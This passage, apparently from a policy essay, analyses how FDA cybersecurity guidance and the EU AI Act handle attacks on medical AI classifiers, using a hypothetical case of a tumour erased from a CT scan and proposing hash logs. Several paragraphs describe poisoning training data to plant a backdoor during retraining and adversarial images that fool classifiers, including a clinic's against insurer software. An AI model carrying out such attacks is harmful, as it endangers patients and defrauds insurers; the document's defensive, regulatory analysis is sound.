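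The recommendations still matter because FDA can turn down a product for poor security. In the agency's example, a company applies to sell nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed to protect against a newly discovered threat. If the company couldn't supply adequate data in response, FDA would probably refuse clearance.

Some of FDA's advice closely matches the defences for medical images. A device should be able to prove that data came from a trusted source and that nobody has changed it in transit or in storage. FDA prefers strong cryptography for this, and a CT scanner that signed every image would follow the advice well. The agency also points out that data can pass such checks and still be invalid.

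FDA recommends that devices detect and log suspected attacks, and store the logs elsewhere for investigators to examine later. It also recommends that manufacturers document where the logs are and how the system archives or recycles them, but its logging advice gives no retention period. Its examples of events to log include login attempts, changes to settings and unusual network traffic, but not the classifier's input or score. Such a log might reveal an intruder who used a stolen password, but it would not reveal an adversarial image from a clinic's own camera.

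The guidance suits AI badly in its treatment of algorithm changes. FDA considers a change to an algorithm unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the architecture, software structure and connectivity stay the same, and it lets companies submit less documentation for such changes. Retraining a classifier seems to qualify, because it changes the network's parameters and leaves its layers the same. But an attacker who poisons the training data can use retraining to plant a backdoor. The guidance's appendix on security controls mentions neither data poisoning nor adversarial examples. It does recommend that companies preserve the full software environment in which they built a product, which would help an auditor rerun an old model.

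FDA notes that HIPAA may separately require manufacturers and other organisations to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of health information. An intruder who copies a scan violates its confidentiality, and one who removes a tumour from it violates its integrity.

### A tumour missing from a scan

Suppose a hospital takes a CT scan of a patient's chest in October 2028, and neither the classifier nor the radiologist finds anything. In June 2030, another hospital discovers a large tumour. A radiologist looks at the 2028 scan again and still sees no trace of it. Either the tumour grew unusually fast or someone removed it from the scan.

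In the EU, the AI Act's logging duties probably don't apply if the vendor first sold that model of classifier before August 2028 and has not redesigned it. The investigator must then rely on device law and on whatever the hospital kept. If the model is newer, the hospital must cooperate with the national authority, which can ask for the logs. But the six-month minimum for keeping them ended in April 2029, so by June 2030 the vendor and the hospital may both have deleted their logs. The authority would then have to argue that six months was not appropriate for a product that looks for cancer.

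In the US, FDA could consult the vendor's application if the device was subject to section 524B. The application would list the components and perhaps describe where the logs are. Whether the logs from 2028 still exist would depend largely on the product's settings, the hospital's contract with the vendor and the hospital's record-keeping.

The last column of the table is an estimate, since there is no confirmed case to go by.

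| Evidence | AI Act, Articles 12 to 73 | Section 524B and FDA guidance | Available in June 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record that the classifier ran | Required, for at least six months | Security logs recommended | Perhaps |
| Score and model version | Only if they count as relevant events | Tracking of software changes recommended | Perhaps, from the vendor |
| The image the classifier received, or its hash | Not specified for medical devices | Not specified | Probably not |
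| Scanner's signature | Not specified | Proof of data's origin recommended | Probably not |
| List of software components | Not specified in the articles above | Required | Yes, for newer products |
| Tests with adversarial examples | Protective measures required "where appropriate" | Not among the listed security controls | Depends on the vendor |

The investigator would probably find the scan in the PACS, the radiologist's report and some login records, but these might not be enough to establish what happened. If an intruder altered the scan before it reached the PACS, even a logged hash of the classifier's input would match the altered copy stored there. A signature from the scanner could reveal the change, but neither the AI Act articles nor section 524B specifically requires one.

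Articles 26 and 73 require hospitals and vendors to deal with the authorities, so a private party, such as a patient's lawyer or an insurer, would need a contract, a court order or some other law to get the same records as a regulator.

The device rules are even less useful in a payment dispute. A clinic that adds noise to a photograph to get a mole removal approved is attacking the insurer's software. Software that only decides whether to pay is probably not a medical device under European or US law, so the insurer's best protection is a contract that requires the clinic to keep original photographs.

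### Stricter duties for a rare threat

Hospitals and manufacturers have long waited for each other to act on DICOM signatures, which is a good argument for stricter duties. A legal duty with a fixed start date could end this standoff, because all manufacturers would have to act at the same time.

Supporters of stricter rules also worry about who checks the vendor. TÜV-Verband warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' position on the device reform would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks. The association's members carry out these checks, so it has an interest in keeping them. But a dishonest vendor will not report its own backdoor, so an outsider needs to see how the vendor trained the model.

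Opponents can point out that hospitals face frequent ransomware attacks but no confirmed attacks on clinical AI. A hospital that spends its security budget on signing keys has less to spend on backups. The European Union itself concluded in July that delays to standards and national bodies had made complying with the AI Act more burdensome than expected. Speakers at an industry conference in Barcelona also called for a simpler European framework for AI in healthcare products, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*. A small vendor facing new duties might decide not to sell its product in Europe, and patients there would lose the benefit. Keeping more images for longer would also give thieves more to steal.

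These objections are much stronger against some duties than others. Compulsory adversarial training could make a classifier less accurate for every honest patient, and a rule against unsigned scans could delay emergency care. A duty to log hashes would do neither. For each image, the software could record a hash of the input, a hash of the model, the score and the time in about 80 bytes. A million scans a year would need 80 MB, so 20 years of records would fit on a cheap memory stick. The log wouldn't need patients' names, because anyone with the file the classifier received could compute its hash and find the entry.

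Such a log would show whether someone had swapped the model or altered only the classifier's copy of a scan. It wouldn't solve the missing-tumour case, which needs a signature at the scanner. The main cost would be changing each product's software, but vendors of new products in Europe have to build automatic logs by August 2028 anyway.

The EU could encourage this without amending the Act again. Article 12 already requires logs of relevant events, and the Commission could name these four items in the guidelines it must issue on applying that article. Including them in the technical standards now in preparation would have more effect, because a vendor that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. In the US, FDA could add the items to its examples of events to log. It would not have to wait for Congress, because it can revise its own guidance and has done so twice since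 the start of 2025.
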